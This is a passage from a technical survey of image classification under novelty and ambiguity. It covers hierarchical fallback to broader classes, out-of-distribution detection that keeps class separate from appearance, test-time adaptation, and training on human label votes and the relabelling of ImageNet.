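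Lang and colleagues found a more direct exception. They trained networks to recognise species while penalising features that revealed the genus, family or order, to make the networks rely on what is peculiar to each species instead of what its relatives share. A moderate penalty raised the one-step AUROC for birds from 0.680 to 0.699 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Increasing the penalty improved rejection further but lowered accuracy, and eventually both got worse.

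The benefit is smaller than it first appears. Training that encouraged the network to learn the genus, family and order raised the bird figure to 0.693, and on insects both methods reached 0.766. The penalty also worsened detection of more distant objects.

### Falling back to a broader class

A classifier that can't name an animal exactly may still know roughly what it is. Suppose its known classes are husky, malamute, wolf and cat, and its developers have arranged them in a tree. Husky and malamute belong to "dog", dog and wolf belong to "canine", and canine and cat belong to "animal". The probability of a broader class is the sum over the known classes inside it. A photograph of a coyote might give these results:

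| Class | Probability |
|---|---|
| Husky | 0.40 |
| Malamute | 0.35 |
| Wolf | 0.15 |
| Cat | 0.10 |
| Dog (husky + malamute) | 0.75 |
| Canine (dog + wolf) | 0.90 |
| Animal (canine + cat) | 1.00 |

The system returns the narrowest class with a probability of at least 0.90, which is "canine". This answer is correct, even though the classifier has never seen a coyote and its best guess, husky, is wrong. A lower threshold gives a narrower answer with a higher risk of error. *A novel approach to navigate the taxonomic hierarchy* (2025) describes a system for medicinal plants that works down from phylum to species and stops when its confidence falls below 0.6. With that threshold, the system here would label the coyote "dog".

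Broader answers are more often correct for known classes. In the bird experiment, the network named the right species 67.4% of the time, but its answer belonged to the right genus 74.9% of the time, the right family 81.7% and the right order 89.8%.

The method fails if the network puts nearly all its probability on one wrong breed. If the coyote gets 0.97 for husky and 0.01 for each of the other classes, "husky" passes the threshold by itself. The probabilities add up to 0.98 for dog and 0.99 for canine, so the method would answer "canine" only with a threshold above 0.98 and no higher than 0.99. With that threshold, it would also fail to name the breed of any real husky that gets 0.97 for husky. Adding up probabilities helps when the network spreads them across related classes, but the familiarity trap often leads it to put nearly all the probability on one.

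### Methods designed for broader answers

Hierarchical novelty detection aims to give each image of a new class the narrowest correct label in a tree of classes. Early methods took two main approaches. One works down from the top of the tree, with a separate classifier and novelty threshold at every branch, but the thresholds are hard to set without examples of new classes. The other trains a single classifier to choose among the known classes and extra outputs such as "some other dog". There are no real training examples for those outputs either, so images of known breeds usually stand in for the unknown dogs.

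In *ProHOC*, Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2025) instead train a separate network for each level of the tree. A network trained only to tell dogs from cats may learn the shape of ears and tails, which a new dog breed shares with known breeds, while the breed network may depend on coat patterns that the new breed lacks. The dog-or-cat network should then be confident about an image of the new breed, and the breed network should be unsure.

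On new classes, the networks for broad levels were more accurate than sums of probabilities from the most detailed network. At the correct level of the tree, their accuracy was 76.5% against 73.6% on iNaturalist19, a collection of plant and animal photos, and 67.3% against 50.3% on aircraft. On a subset of ImageNet, the difference was only 1.6 percentage points.

To decide whether an image shows a new member of a group, the method combines two signs of doubt. Let P be the total probability that the network for the next level down gives to the group's known members, and let H be the entropy of how that total divides among them:

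doubt = H + (1 − P)

probability of a new member, given the group = doubt / (doubt + P)

For the group "dog" in the example, P is 0.75. Husky and malamute share it almost equally, so H is 0.69 and the doubt is 0.94. Given that the animal is a dog, the probability that it is a new kind of dog is 0.94 / 1.69 = 0.56. For the overconfident network, P is 0.98, H is 0.06, and the same calculation gives only 0.07. The formula makes stopping at a broad class more likely than simple addition does, but it too depends on the detailed network's output being somewhat uncertain.

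The method repeats this at each branch and multiplies the probabilities along every path. It then picks the answer with the smallest expected number of steps along the tree from the correct one. The next table shows how often the answers were exactly right, averaged over classes. A classifier that always names a specific class gets every new class wrong by definition.

| Collection | Known classes, always naming a specific class | Known classes, *ProHOC* | New classes, *ProHOC* |
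|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist19 | 72.4% | 57.7% | 35.6% |
| ImageNet subset | 79.7% | 62.5% | 30.3% |
| Aircraft | 84.7% | 78.0% | 22.7% |

A cautious system loses some detail on known classes, since it sometimes answers "dog" for a husky it could have named. This loss may matter less than it appears from the percentages. On iNaturalist19, the average distance from the right answer fell from 2.23 steps to 1.10 for new classes, and from 0.85 to 0.78 for known ones. On the ImageNet subset, however, the distance for known classes rose from 0.82 to 0.96.

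The main difficulty is deciding how specific a label to give. When Wallin and colleagues gave the system the correct level of specificity for each iNaturalist19 image, it named the right group for 75.9% of new classes, compared with 35.6% without this information. Its networks often had enough information to place a new species in the right group, but not to determine that the label should be no more specific.

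*Learning State-Based Node Representations from a Class Hierarchy* (Pyakurel and Yu, 2025) addresses the same problem with a single network that scores every class in the tree, broad or specific, and compares complete paths through the tree.

Another way to improve these decisions is to train on unlabelled images that include new classes. Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, first checked whether a ProHOC system's own predictions could serve as labels. Higher confidence meant higher accuracy when the prediction was a specific class, but not when it was a broad one. Still, 59.2% of the broad predictions were right or merely too broad, and the most common result was a prediction one level too high in the class hierarchy.

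They therefore use a weaker kind of label. If the probabilities for "dog" and everything below it add up to more than 0.95, the image counts in training as some kind of dog, known or new. Even so, images of new classes increasingly received overly specific labels as training went on, so the network was gradually learning to mistake new classes for known ones. Correct labels mostly appeared early and wrong ones late, so the researchers stopped assigning new images to a group after the early labels.

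With 20 labelled images per known class on iNaturalist19, the average distance for new classes fell from 0.81 steps to 0.69, slightly better than the 0.71 of a system trained on every available label but no unlabelled images. On the ImageNet subset the improvement was smaller, from 1.73 to 1.64. The new classes in the tests had also appeared, without labels, in training. The results therefore apply to a system that has been collecting images in the field for some time, and less to one that encounters a class for the first time.

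*NEST* (2026) extends broader answers to object detection, where one picture may contain several unknown objects. It keeps a group only if at least two of its branches contain known classes. If a classifier's known classes include huskies and malamutes but no other canines, "canine" and "dog" contain the same known classes, and the training images don't show how the two groups differ. The classifier would then have no basis for calling a coyote a canine but not a dog.

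The tree must also reflect what things look like. In one ImageNet-based hierarchy that Wallin and colleagues examined, a computer keyboard was nine steps away from a laptop, while digital and analogue clocks were side by side. They rearranged parts of the hierarchy before testing, because a classifier can't be expected to find the right group from an image if the group's members don't look alike.

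## Why tolerating change conflicts with noticing new classes

A classifier of dogs, wolves and horses should accept a dog in fog and reject a coyote in clear daylight. Class and appearance can each be familiar or not, which gives four cases:

| | Familiar appearance | Changed appearance |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | Clear photo of a dog: accept | Dog in fog: accept |
| New class | Clear photo of a coyote: reject | Coyote in fog: reject |

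A detector should separate the top row from the bottom row. But fog hides fur and muzzle, so a detector that treats missing features as a sign of novelty will also flag dogs in fog. Suppose the largest logit is 4 for a clear image of a dog, 3 for a clear image of a coyote and 2 for a dog in fog. Any threshold that accepts the dog in fog also accepts the coyote.

Many tests don't reveal this problem because they compare ordinary photographs of known classes with photographs of new objects from another collection, which usually differ in style as well as class. A detector can then succeed by detecting the difference in style alone.

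### Measuring class and appearance separately

To isolate the effect of class, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) built *ImageNet-OOD*, a set of 31,807 images from 637 new classes. The images come from ImageNet-21K, which was collected in the same way as ImageNet. They removed classes that overlap with known ones, such as "frozen dessert" (ImageNet has "ice cream"), and classes that people can't reliably tell from known ones in a photo, such as "viola" (ImageNet has "violin"). They also left out all living things, which ImageNet's category tree sorts inconsistently, so the set tests classifiers on new objects but not on new species such as coyotes.

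They tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. The table gives average AUROCs for six of the scores. Each column compares the new classes with a different kind of known-class image.

| Score | Ordinary photos | Corrupted photos (ImageNet-C) | Art and other renditions (ImageNet-R) | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.798 | 0.555 | 0.480 | 0.464 |
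| Largest logit | 0.805 | 0.523 | 0.404 | 0.410 |
| Energy | 0.799 | 0.515 | 0.389 | 0.399 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.593 | 0.397 | 0.369 | 0.263 |
| ViM | 0.798 | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.318 |
| ASH | 0.795 | 0.515 | 0.462 | 0.418 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the score usually ranks the known class as newer than the new one. ViM does this in about 68% of comparisons between a sketch of a known class and a new object. On ordinary photos, none of the nine scores beat the largest softmax probability by 0.01 or more. ASH beat it by 0.055 on OpenImage-O, but those photos come from a different source, so some of that lead probably came from differences in style.

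Energy, ViM and ReAct detected sketches and paintings more readily than new objects, even when both were similarly far from ImageNet. The researchers measured this distance with a separate network, from each image to its closest ImageNet image. They also zoomed in on a photo of an ostrich. The classifier remained 98% confident in the right label, but the share of new-class images that ViM ranked as more novel than the ostrich photo fell from over 99% to 62%.

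They also applied the scores to networks with random weights, for which no class is familiar. Blurred photos still tended to score as new and noisy ones as known, so some of this sensitivity to appearance exists before training.

Rejecting a sketch is arguably right if the classifier would mislabel it, so Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran a second test in which the detector had to reject every image the classifier got wrong, whether its class was known or new. The largest softmax probability again did best. With renditions as the known images, its AUROC was 0.761, compared with 0.664 for energy and 0.671 for ViM, so the newer scores' stronger reaction to appearance did not make them better at catching mistakes.

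### Counting changed images as known

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) proposed a stricter test that counts changed images of known classes as known. Zhang and colleagues later adopted the idea in OpenOOD v1.5.

In one version, a small network learns the handwritten digits of MNIST. The known test images also include postal digits and photographed house numbers. One of the new collections, notMNIST, contains letters in many typefaces, and the table shows how well four scores detected them.

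| Score | AUROC, only MNIST digits as known | AUROC, changed digits included |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.888 | 0.325 |
| Energy | 0.997 | 0.255 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.884 | 0.791 |
| SEM | 0.995 | 0.967 |

Style alone is nearly enough to solve the easier version. A score based only on the averages and spreads of the network's first-layer activations, which reflect an image's style much more than its content, reached 0.998.

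Their own method, SEM, removes this style information from the score:

SEM = log p(all features) − log p(style features)

where p measures how common such features are among the training images. A dog in fog has unusual features, but much of what is unusual about them is style, and the subtraction cancels it. The formula assumes that class and style are independent. That assumption fails if, for example, most of the training wolves stand in snow.

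SEM's advantage over the largest softmax probability varied widely. In a test with chest X-rays, images from other hospitals counted as known, and CT scans and bone X-rays counted as new. SEM averaged an AUROC of 0.972 on this test, compared with 0.217 for the largest softmax probability. When the known classes came from CIFAR-10 and the new classes were similar to them, the figures were much closer, at 0.757 and 0.716.

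Removing style also discards useful evidence. When only MNIST digits counted as known, SEM detected pictures of textures with an AUROC of 0.773, compared with 0.999 for the energy score. A developer who expects stable conditions and only unknown objects that are very different from the known classes may therefore do better with a score that responds to style.

### What outlier exposure costs

Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of outlier images. If a photo of a dog in fog resembles those outliers more than it resembles the training photos of dogs, the network's prediction for it will also have low confidence.

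Li and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 normally on CIFAR-10 and another with outlier exposure. They tested both on corrupted images and on photographs of the same classes from two other collections. Outlier exposure improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on the changed images by more than ten percentage points.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, found a similar loss on CIFAR-10 images with added noise:

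| Training | Accuracy, ordinary images | Accuracy, noisy images | FPR at 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.1% | 87.4% | 42.0% |
| Outlier exposure | 96.0% | 72.6% | 6.6% |
| Penalty for low energy on outliers | 96.1% | 79.0% | 3.6% |
| DUL, their own method | 96.0% | 88.0% | 5.9% |

Accuracy on ordinary images barely changed, so a developer who tested only on those would miss the damage.

How much outlier exposure raises the error rate on noisy images depends on how heavily training weights the outliers. In a separate series of runs, the lightest weight cut FPR at 95 from 35.2% to 8.4% and raised the error rate from 9.6% to 13.6%. A weight a thousand times heavier cut FPR at 95 only a little further, to 5.6%, but raised the error rate by more than twice as much, to 18.5%.

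On a 200-class subset of ImageNet, outlier exposure lowered accuracy on noisy images by only 0.1 percentage points. But it also helped much less, reducing FPR at 95 from 58.2% to 53.6%.

### Adapting to a stream that contains new classes

Test-time adaptation keeps training a classifier on the unlabelled images it receives in use. For each batch, a well-known method called TENT first normalises the network's features using the averages and spreads of that batch instead of the stored ones. This can correct for a change, such as fog, that affects every image. TENT then adjusts a small set of scaling parameters to lower the entropy of the predictions. For a dog in fog, the class probabilities might move from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05.

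Making predictions more confident helps if the leading class is usually right. For a coyote, a class the network was not trained on, the leading class is always wrong, and the update pushes the network towards a confident "wolf". The scaling parameters affect every image, so the update can also worsen predictions for dogs and wolves. *Unified Entropy Optimization for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* (Gao, Zhang and Liu, 2024) adds that new classes distort the batch averages.

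The test streams were half heavily corrupted CIFAR images and half house numbers with the same corruption. Accuracy measures classification of the known classes, and AUROC measures detection of the house numbers.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 81.7% | 0.779 | 53.3% | 0.606 |
| New batch averages only | 84.2% | 0.804 | 57.2% | 0.725 |
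| TENT | 79.4% | 0.654 | 54.7% | 0.650 |
| TENT with UniEnt | 84.3% | 0.923 | 59.1% | 0.893 |

On CIFAR-10, TENT did worse than no adaptation. Replacing the averages helped on both collections despite the new classes, so lowering the entropy seems to have caused most of the harm. *Towards Robust Multimodal Open-set Test-time Adaptation via Adaptive Entropy-aware Optimization* (2025) explains why detection suffers. New classes are easiest to detect when their predictions have much higher entropy than those for known classes, and TENT narrows this gap by lowering the entropy of both. Lee, Das and colleagues (2023) had warned in *Towards Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation Utilizing the Wisdom of Crowds in Entropy Minimization* that long adaptation does serious damage in road scenes with unfamiliar objects such as guardrails.

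UniEnt, the remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, first sorts the incoming images into two groups. It measures how closely each image's features match the nearest class average in the original network and fits two overlapping bell curves to the results. It then lowers the entropy of the network's predictions for the better-matching group and raises it for the other. House numbers are fairly easy to separate from animals and vehicles because they look nothing like them, but coyotes might not form a separate group from wolves.

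The approach is also somewhat circular, because the system needs a detector that already works on changed images before it can safely adapt to them. Hu, Bian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty-Aware Prototype Learning for Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation* that severe corruption can make a classifier uncertain about images of known classes while it is confident about some images of new ones. They therefore sort images by both similarity to the known classes and estimated uncertainty. On a measure that combines correct labelling of known classes with rejection of new ones, their method beat the strongest alternatives by an average of 2.1 percentage points on the CIFAR tests and 1.3 on a small version of ImageNet.

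### ΔEnergy and T-QPM

Two recent methods use CLIP to pursue both goals. CLIP can classify an image by comparing its features with those of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *△Energy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) computes the energy of these similarities, sets the highest one to zero and computes the energy again. The energy should change a lot for a known object, because it should depend heavily on the object's best match. In the experiments, the method repeats this for the second-highest similarity and averages the two changes.

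The result is closely tied to the softmax probability. Removing a class with probability p leaves a share of about 1 − p of the sum inside the energy formula, so

energy change ≈ −log(1 − p)

If ΔEnergy removed only the top class, it would rank images almost exactly as the largest softmax probability does. The second class affects the score when two classes share the probability. A husky image with probabilities of 0.49 for dog and 0.49 for wolf scores 0.67, while an image with 0.49 for one class and the rest spread thinly over many scores only about 0.34.

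Zhu and colleagues treated 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and the rest as new. They took changed images, including sketches and art, from four ImageNet variants. ΔEnergy separated the changed known images from the new classes with an AUROC of 0.787. Ordinary energy reached 0.672, but the largest softmax probability did almost the same as ΔEnergy, at 0.786. Their proof that ΔEnergy works assumes that a known image has a higher top similarity than a new one, which may fail when the known image is a dog in fog and the new one is a clear coyote.

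They also propose a training method, EBM, which adjusts only the context words of the phrases (the "a photo of a" part), using 16 images per class. EBM masks the image features that contribute least to the best match and adds a penalty for any resulting rise in energy to the usual classification loss. They argue that this helps with changed images, on the assumption that masking and changes in appearance both move the features only slightly.

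EBM labelled 63.3% of changed images correctly, compared with 62.8% for CRoFT, an earlier method with the same two aims. Its AUROC for separating changed images from images of new classes was also higher, at 0.819 against 0.763, although some of this gain may come from using ΔEnergy as the score. Its accuracy on ordinary images was slightly lower, at 81.5% against 82.0%.

*T-QPM* (Naiknaware and Sekeh, 2026) addresses known classes whose appearance drifts over time. It requires a caption for every test image and labelled images of the known classes from each period. It compares the image and its caption each with the class names and with the typical pattern of class scores in that period. Training chooses two of the weights that combine these four comparisons. It penalises differences between the novelty scores of a clean image and its corrupted copy, and sudden changes in the share of known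 images accepted. CLIP stays frozen, so this training can neither harm nor improve the labels CLIP gives to changed images.

One test of T-QPM used 100 known classes photographed over ten periods and new images from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. Its FPR at 95 was 17.4% in an early period and 20.5% in a late one, compared with 24.8% and 30.8% for the next best method. Removing the penalty for reacting to corruption raised FPR at 95 from 10.3% to 19.6%. But the 10.3% does not match the 17.4% given elsewhere for the full method on the same two collections, so the size of the gains is uncertain. The known and new images also come from different sources, so the method may partly be detecting the source.

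### Whether the trade-off is necessary

The strongest theoretical case for a trade-off is a theorem by Zhang, Feng and colleagues. With K known classes, it sets a minimum for a network's cross-entropy loss on changed images of known classes:

loss on changed images ≥ C − √2 × √(outlier loss on new classes − log K) − 2d

C is a constant for a given type of network and pair of image groups. The outlier loss is lowest, at log K, when the network splits its probability evenly for images of new classes. The square root is then zero, and the minimum loss on changed images is highest. The last term, d, measures how differently networks of that type can treat changed images and new classes. If d is large, the minimum is too low to matter. The researchers expect d to be limited because some new objects closely resemble known ones. This is plausible for new classes such as coyotes but less so for aeroplanes.

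A network can have a high loss and still label every image correctly. If it gave every image of a dog in fog a probability of 0.4 for dog and 0.3 each for wolf and horse, its loss on those images would be 0.92, but all its labels would be right. The theorem also concerns detectors that signal novelty by splitting probability evenly between the known classes, and a network can signal novelty in other ways.

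DUL (decoupled uncertainty learning) reads the network's outputs as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes a range of possible class probabilities. Parameters of 8, 1 and 1 give the same average probabilities as 80, 10 and 10, namely 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, but with a much wider range around them. DUL trains the network to widen the range on outliers while keeping the average probabilities as they were. The width can then serve as a novelty score without reducing the network's confidence in the best-fitting known class.

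The researchers also added DUL's constraint on the average probabilities to the two older methods. With outlier exposure, accuracy on noisy images recovered from 72.6% to 87.4%, but FPR at 95 rose from 6.6% to 29.6%, because the constraint prevents the even split that outlier exposure is meant to produce. The energy penalty doesn't explicitly require an even split. With the constraint, it reached 87.5% accuracy on noisy images and an FPR at 95 of 6.2%, though accuracy on ordinary images fell by about one percentage point.

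These results suggest that the losses of ten points or more come from the training objective and are avoidable, at least for added noise and when suitable outliers are available. Li and colleagues still regard detection and generalisation as fundamentally different goals, because developers design networks so that changes in appearance don't affect the predictions. That is a good reason not to use those predictions to detect fog, but it doesn't show that a network that tolerates fog must also fail to notice new classes such as coyotes.

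Some conflict would remain under any objective. In thick enough fog, a coyote and a wolf can produce the same image, and a detector must then accept both or reject both.

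## Ambiguous images and human disagreement

Thick fog can also make a husky look the same as a wolf. The classifier should then give both dog and wolf a substantial probability, but the usual way of training discourages this.

### What counts as ambiguous

Weiss and colleagues call an image x truly ambiguous if

P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c

where P(c | x) is the true probability of class c given the image, whatever a network computes. Taken strictly, this includes a photograph with a one in a thousand chance of showing a wolf, so in practice the size of the second probability matters.

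A wrong label is a different problem from ambiguity. If a clear photograph of a dog is labelled "horse", that label has a true probability of zero and only needs to be corrected. An invalid image, such as the aeroplane, has no correct class.

An image can lie on a network's decision boundary, where two classes get equal probabilities, without being ambiguous. The boundary depends on the network, while ambiguity depends only on the image and the classes. If a poorly trained network's boundary runs through clear photographs of dogs, more labelled photographs of this kind will help to move it. More photographs of animals in thick fog may not help, because their labels can't be predicted from the pixels. Weiss and colleagues therefore advise giving ambiguous images the lowest priority when choosing what to label for further training.

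An ambiguous image can still have a correct label. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, give the example of someone who means to write a 7 but produces a digit that most readers take for a 1. The label 7 records what the writer intended, which the image doesn't show.

### Where ambiguity comes from

The husky in fog is ambiguous because information is missing, so a sharper photograph would resolve the ambiguity. Images can also be ambiguous because class definitions overlap, which a sharper photograph doesn't fix. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) point out in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that ImageNet has separate classes for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and for "laptop" and "notebook".

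Definitions can also leave a gap between classes. Chung, Park and colleagues, in *Phantom of Benchmark Dataset*, describe tadpoles that have grown legs, which could count as tadpoles or frogs, and cars with a tiny scratch, which could count as normal or damaged. Their training set for car damage had 4,757 clear images and 5,552 ambiguous ones. A network trained on the clear images alone was 91.0% accurate on clear test images. Assigning ambiguous images to one class or the other lowered accuracy in every arrangement they tried, to 73.9% in the worst case.

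They found even larger losses when they added red pandas to a classifier of pandas and raccoons. But red pandas are a new class that resembles the known ones, and an expert would have no doubt about what they are.

A picture may also contain several objects. If it shows a monitor and a keyboard on a desk, both labels are right and there is no reason to be unsure about either. The only difficulty is that the classifier must choose one. The best answer is "monitor and keyboard", whereas for the husky it is "dog or wolf".

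### What votes measure

Nobody can observe P(c | x) directly, so researchers estimate it by asking many people to label the same image. If 60% vote for dog and 40% for wolf, the entropy of the vote is

−(0.6 × log 0.6 + 0.4 × log 0.4) = 0.31 + 0.37 = 0.67

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0, and an even split between two classes has an entropy of 0.69. Dividing the entropy by the natural logarithm of the number of classes gives a score between 0 and 1. With ten classes, a 60/40 split between two of them scores 0.29.

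The best-known collection of such votes is CIFAR-10H, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues presented in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). It contains 511,400 votes from 2,571 people on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, an average of 51 per image. The images are only 32 by 32 pixels, so information is often missing. For FER+, up to ten people assigned each small greyscale photograph of a face one of eight expressions, such as sadness, fear or contempt. The definitions of these expressions overlap, and there may be no fact that an expert could use to settle a dispute.

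Votes can also reflect carelessness. Each CIFAR-10H participant labelled 200 images, with an obvious one every 20 trials as a check. The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than 75% of these checks right, so occasional wrong clicks could remain in the data.

Annotators' ignorance is harder to detect. One ImageNet photograph labelled "Saharan horned viper" shows a sidewinder, a species non-experts can hardly distinguish from the viper. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* by tracing the picture to a wildlife biologist in Utah. Non-experts might have split their votes on an image that a specialist finds clear, or agreed on the wrong snake. More votes from similar people would not correct either mistake. Weiss and colleagues treat human disagreement as equivalent to true ambiguity only in simple domains, where people know the subject perfectly.

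### How a single label hides the second reading

Suppose a training set contains 100 nearly identical photographs of animals in fog, 60 of dogs and 40 of wolves, all correctly labelled. If the network gives every photograph the same probability p of being a dog, its average loss is

−0.6 × log p − 0.4 × log(1 − p)

This is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At p = 0.99 it is 1.85, so training discourages overconfidence even though each photograph has only one label.

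Now suppose that nobody knows what the animals are, and that 60% of annotators vote for dog on each photograph. If the developers keep only the majority label, all 100 photographs are labelled "dog", and the loss is −log p, where p is the predicted probability of dog. The accurate answer, p = 0.6, now has a loss of 0.51, compared with 0.01 for p = 0.99, so training pushes the probability of wolf towards zero.

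Recording the true class of each animal doesn't fully solve the problem. Real photographs differ in small details, so a large network can memorise which ones have the label "wolf" and become nearly certain about all of them.

### Eight networks compared with people

Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested whether networks trained on one label per image are uncertain about the images that people label differently. They fine-tuned eight networks from three families, using CIFAR-10's original labels and the majority votes from FER+. They then recorded whether all the annotators agreed on each test image and whether all eight networks agreed.

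| | CIFAR-10H | FER+ |
|---|---|---|
| People agree, networks agree | 33.1% | 22.8% |
| People divided, networks agree | 50.4% | 33.5% |
| People agree, networks divided | 2.6% | 5.2% |
| People divided, networks divided | 13.9% | 38.5% |

They also ranked the images by each network's uncertainty and, separately, by the entropy of the human votes. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

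A single dissenting vote among about 51 is enough to count people as divided, so the 50.4% is less alarming than it sounds. If every annotator clicked a wrong label 2% of the time, all 51 would agree on a clear image only 36% of the time (0.98⁵¹). People would then appear divided on 64% of images even if none were ambiguous, the same share as in CIFAR-10H.

Most of the disputes also appear slight, judging by their entropies. One dissenting vote among 51 gives an entropy of 0.042, and two for the same class give 0.072. The average over CIFAR-10H is 0.075, and Singh and Pakrashi report that most disputed images fall well below it, so many of them probably had only one dissenter. On the 5,044 images where people were divided and the networks agreed, a majority of the networks was wrong on only eight.

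Careless clicks can't explain all the disagreement, however. Random errors at a rate of 2% would produce an average entropy of only about 0.04. The second most popular answers also tended to be sensible, such as horse for a deer or dog for a cat. CIFAR-10H therefore contains ambiguous images, but they make up far less than half of the dataset.

The FER+ figure is more robust. With ten voters and the same 2% error rate, voters would split on only 18% of clear images, whereas people disagreed on 72% of the images. The networks' confidence was again a poor guide to disagreement. Keeping only the faces with an average confidence above 0.95 left about half the test set and lowered the average vote entropy from 0.247 to 0.156, which is the entropy of one dissenting vote in ten.

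Careless votes also lower the correlations, because no network could predict them. The networks' outputs may therefore match real ambiguity somewhat better than 0.24 to 0.55 suggests. Even so, agreement among the networks is a weak sign that an image is clear. On CIFAR-10H, they agreed on 93% of the images where people were unanimous and 78% of those where people were divided.

### Training on the votes

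The obvious remedy is to train on the votes themselves. The loss becomes

−sum over classes of (share of votes for class k) × log p(class k)

For a 60/40 vote, this is lowest when the network outputs 0.6 and 0.4.

Peterson and colleagues tested this in 2019 with eight network designs. Only CIFAR-10's test images had human votes, so they trained on 9,000 of those at a time and tested on the 50,000 ordinary training images. Average accuracy rose from 83.5% to 84.5%. On ImageNet photographs that matched the categories more loosely, such as a zebra for "horse", it rose from 49.4% to 51.4%. The networks' confidence also fell, by a lot when they were wrong but only slightly when they were right.

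They also tested whether softening the labels in other ways would work as well as using people's votes. For the VGG network, the loss against people's votes on held-out images was 0.54 after training on ordinary labels, 0.47 with Mixup and 0.34 with the votes. Training on single labels drawn from the votes worked almost as well, with a loss of 0.35. This fits the fog example, where keeping only the majority label loses the information.

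Label smoothing, another common technique, moves a little probability from the labelled class to all the others. With the classes dog, wolf and horse, it might change every dog's label from 1, 0 and 0 to 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so a husky's label gives horse as much probability as wolf. Valdenegro-Toro notes that multiple annotations cost more but let a network learn which images people find ambiguous.

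Some of the gain in accuracy in the 2019 comparison could have come from better labels rather than from the vote shares, because collecting many votes also corrects wrong labels. Pavlovic and colleagues separated the two effects using handwritten digits from MNIST and synthetic images that blend two digits. About six people per image answered yes, no or unsure for each digit from 0 to 9. The researchers trained small networks on the original labels, the new majority labels or the vote shares. The table gives results for LeNet on images where people disagreed, with accuracy measured against the new majority label.

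| Training labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST divergence | Blended digits accuracy | Blended digits divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.9% | 2.214 | 56.3% | 1.612 |
| New majority | 73.7% | 1.661 | 60.7% | 0.905 |
| Vote shares | 76.6% | 0.669 | 65.1% | 0.479 |

Divergence measures how far the network's probabilities are from the vote shares. It is zero if they match, and 1.18 if a network answers 0.99 and 0.01 when people vote 60/40. Correcting labels produced half of the accuracy gain on the blended digits, while the vote shares produced all of the gain on MNIST. In both collections the vote shares gave by far the lowest divergence, so their main benefit was more realistic probabilities.

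The blended digits also show why a developer shouldn't use a model to generate the vote shares. Their original labels came from another network's probabilities, and in about a third of cases people preferred a different digit. Networks trained on those labels learned them easily, but the networks' confidence was almost unrelated to human uncertainty.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (Singh, Tiwari and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit on photographs, with no gain in accuracy. The researchers chose 1,103 CIFAR-10H images to cover the whole range of disagreement and trained a small classifier on features from a fixed network. Training on votes instead of majority labels left accuracy at about 78%, but lowered the divergence from 0.596 to 0.406 and raised the correlation between the classifier's entropy and that of the votes from 0.35 to 0.49.

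Some researchers argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the share of votes each label receives is the correct training target, not a noisy estimate of it. This is persuasive for facial expressions but less so for snakes, where a network trained on the votes would learn to reproduce the annotators' ignorance.

Pavlovic and colleagues conclude that about six careful votes per image are enough for the gains in calibration. But six votes give little information about any one image. If one person in ten sees a second reading, all six voters will miss it 53% of the time. Training can average such errors over many similar images, but identifying individual ambiguous images requires more votes.

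It takes less compute to leave the network unchanged and fit only the temperature, the single number that divides all logits, to the votes. On CIFAR-10H, *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) found that the best temperature for matching the votes was about 1.3 times the best one for matching single labels. But using it reduced the average squared error by only 0.002 to 0.003, from about 0.14 for ResNet-50. Temperature scaling softens every prediction in the same way, so it can't soften the prediction for an ambiguous husky without also softening the one for an unambiguous horse.

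### What relabelling ImageNet revealed

ImageNet's original labels came from searching the web for pictures of a class and asking people whether each picture showed it. The annotators did not choose among all thousand classes, so a picture found by searching for "monitor" could get that label even if a keyboard was equally prominent.

Beyer and colleagues relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which most researchers use as its test set. They collected suggested labels from several networks, asked five people about each disputed image, and combined the answers using a statistical model of each person's error rate. For animals, they counted the original label as a sixth vote because it drew indirectly on expert websites. About 29% of the relabelled images had several objects or a class with a synonym.

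They also found that networks learn which of several valid labels the annotators tended to choose. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. Picking one of the valid labels at random would match the original label 29.9% of the time, but two of the strongest networks matched it 71.1% of the time. Much of their apparently confident recognition of the computer is therefore skill at predicting which label such scenes have in ImageNet.

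Volkov and colleagues published a more thorough relabelling in August 2026, using seven trained annotators and suggestions from several models. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that 33.3% of the images had more than one valid label. Another 3.8% showed no ImageNet class, which makes them invalid in Weiss and colleagues' sense rather than ambiguous.

Earlier projects estimated that between 11.0% and 21.6% of images had several labels. An intermediate effort covering 625 classes, described in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), put the share at roughly 40%. Estimates of the share of wrong labels also vary, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) cites one of about 20%.

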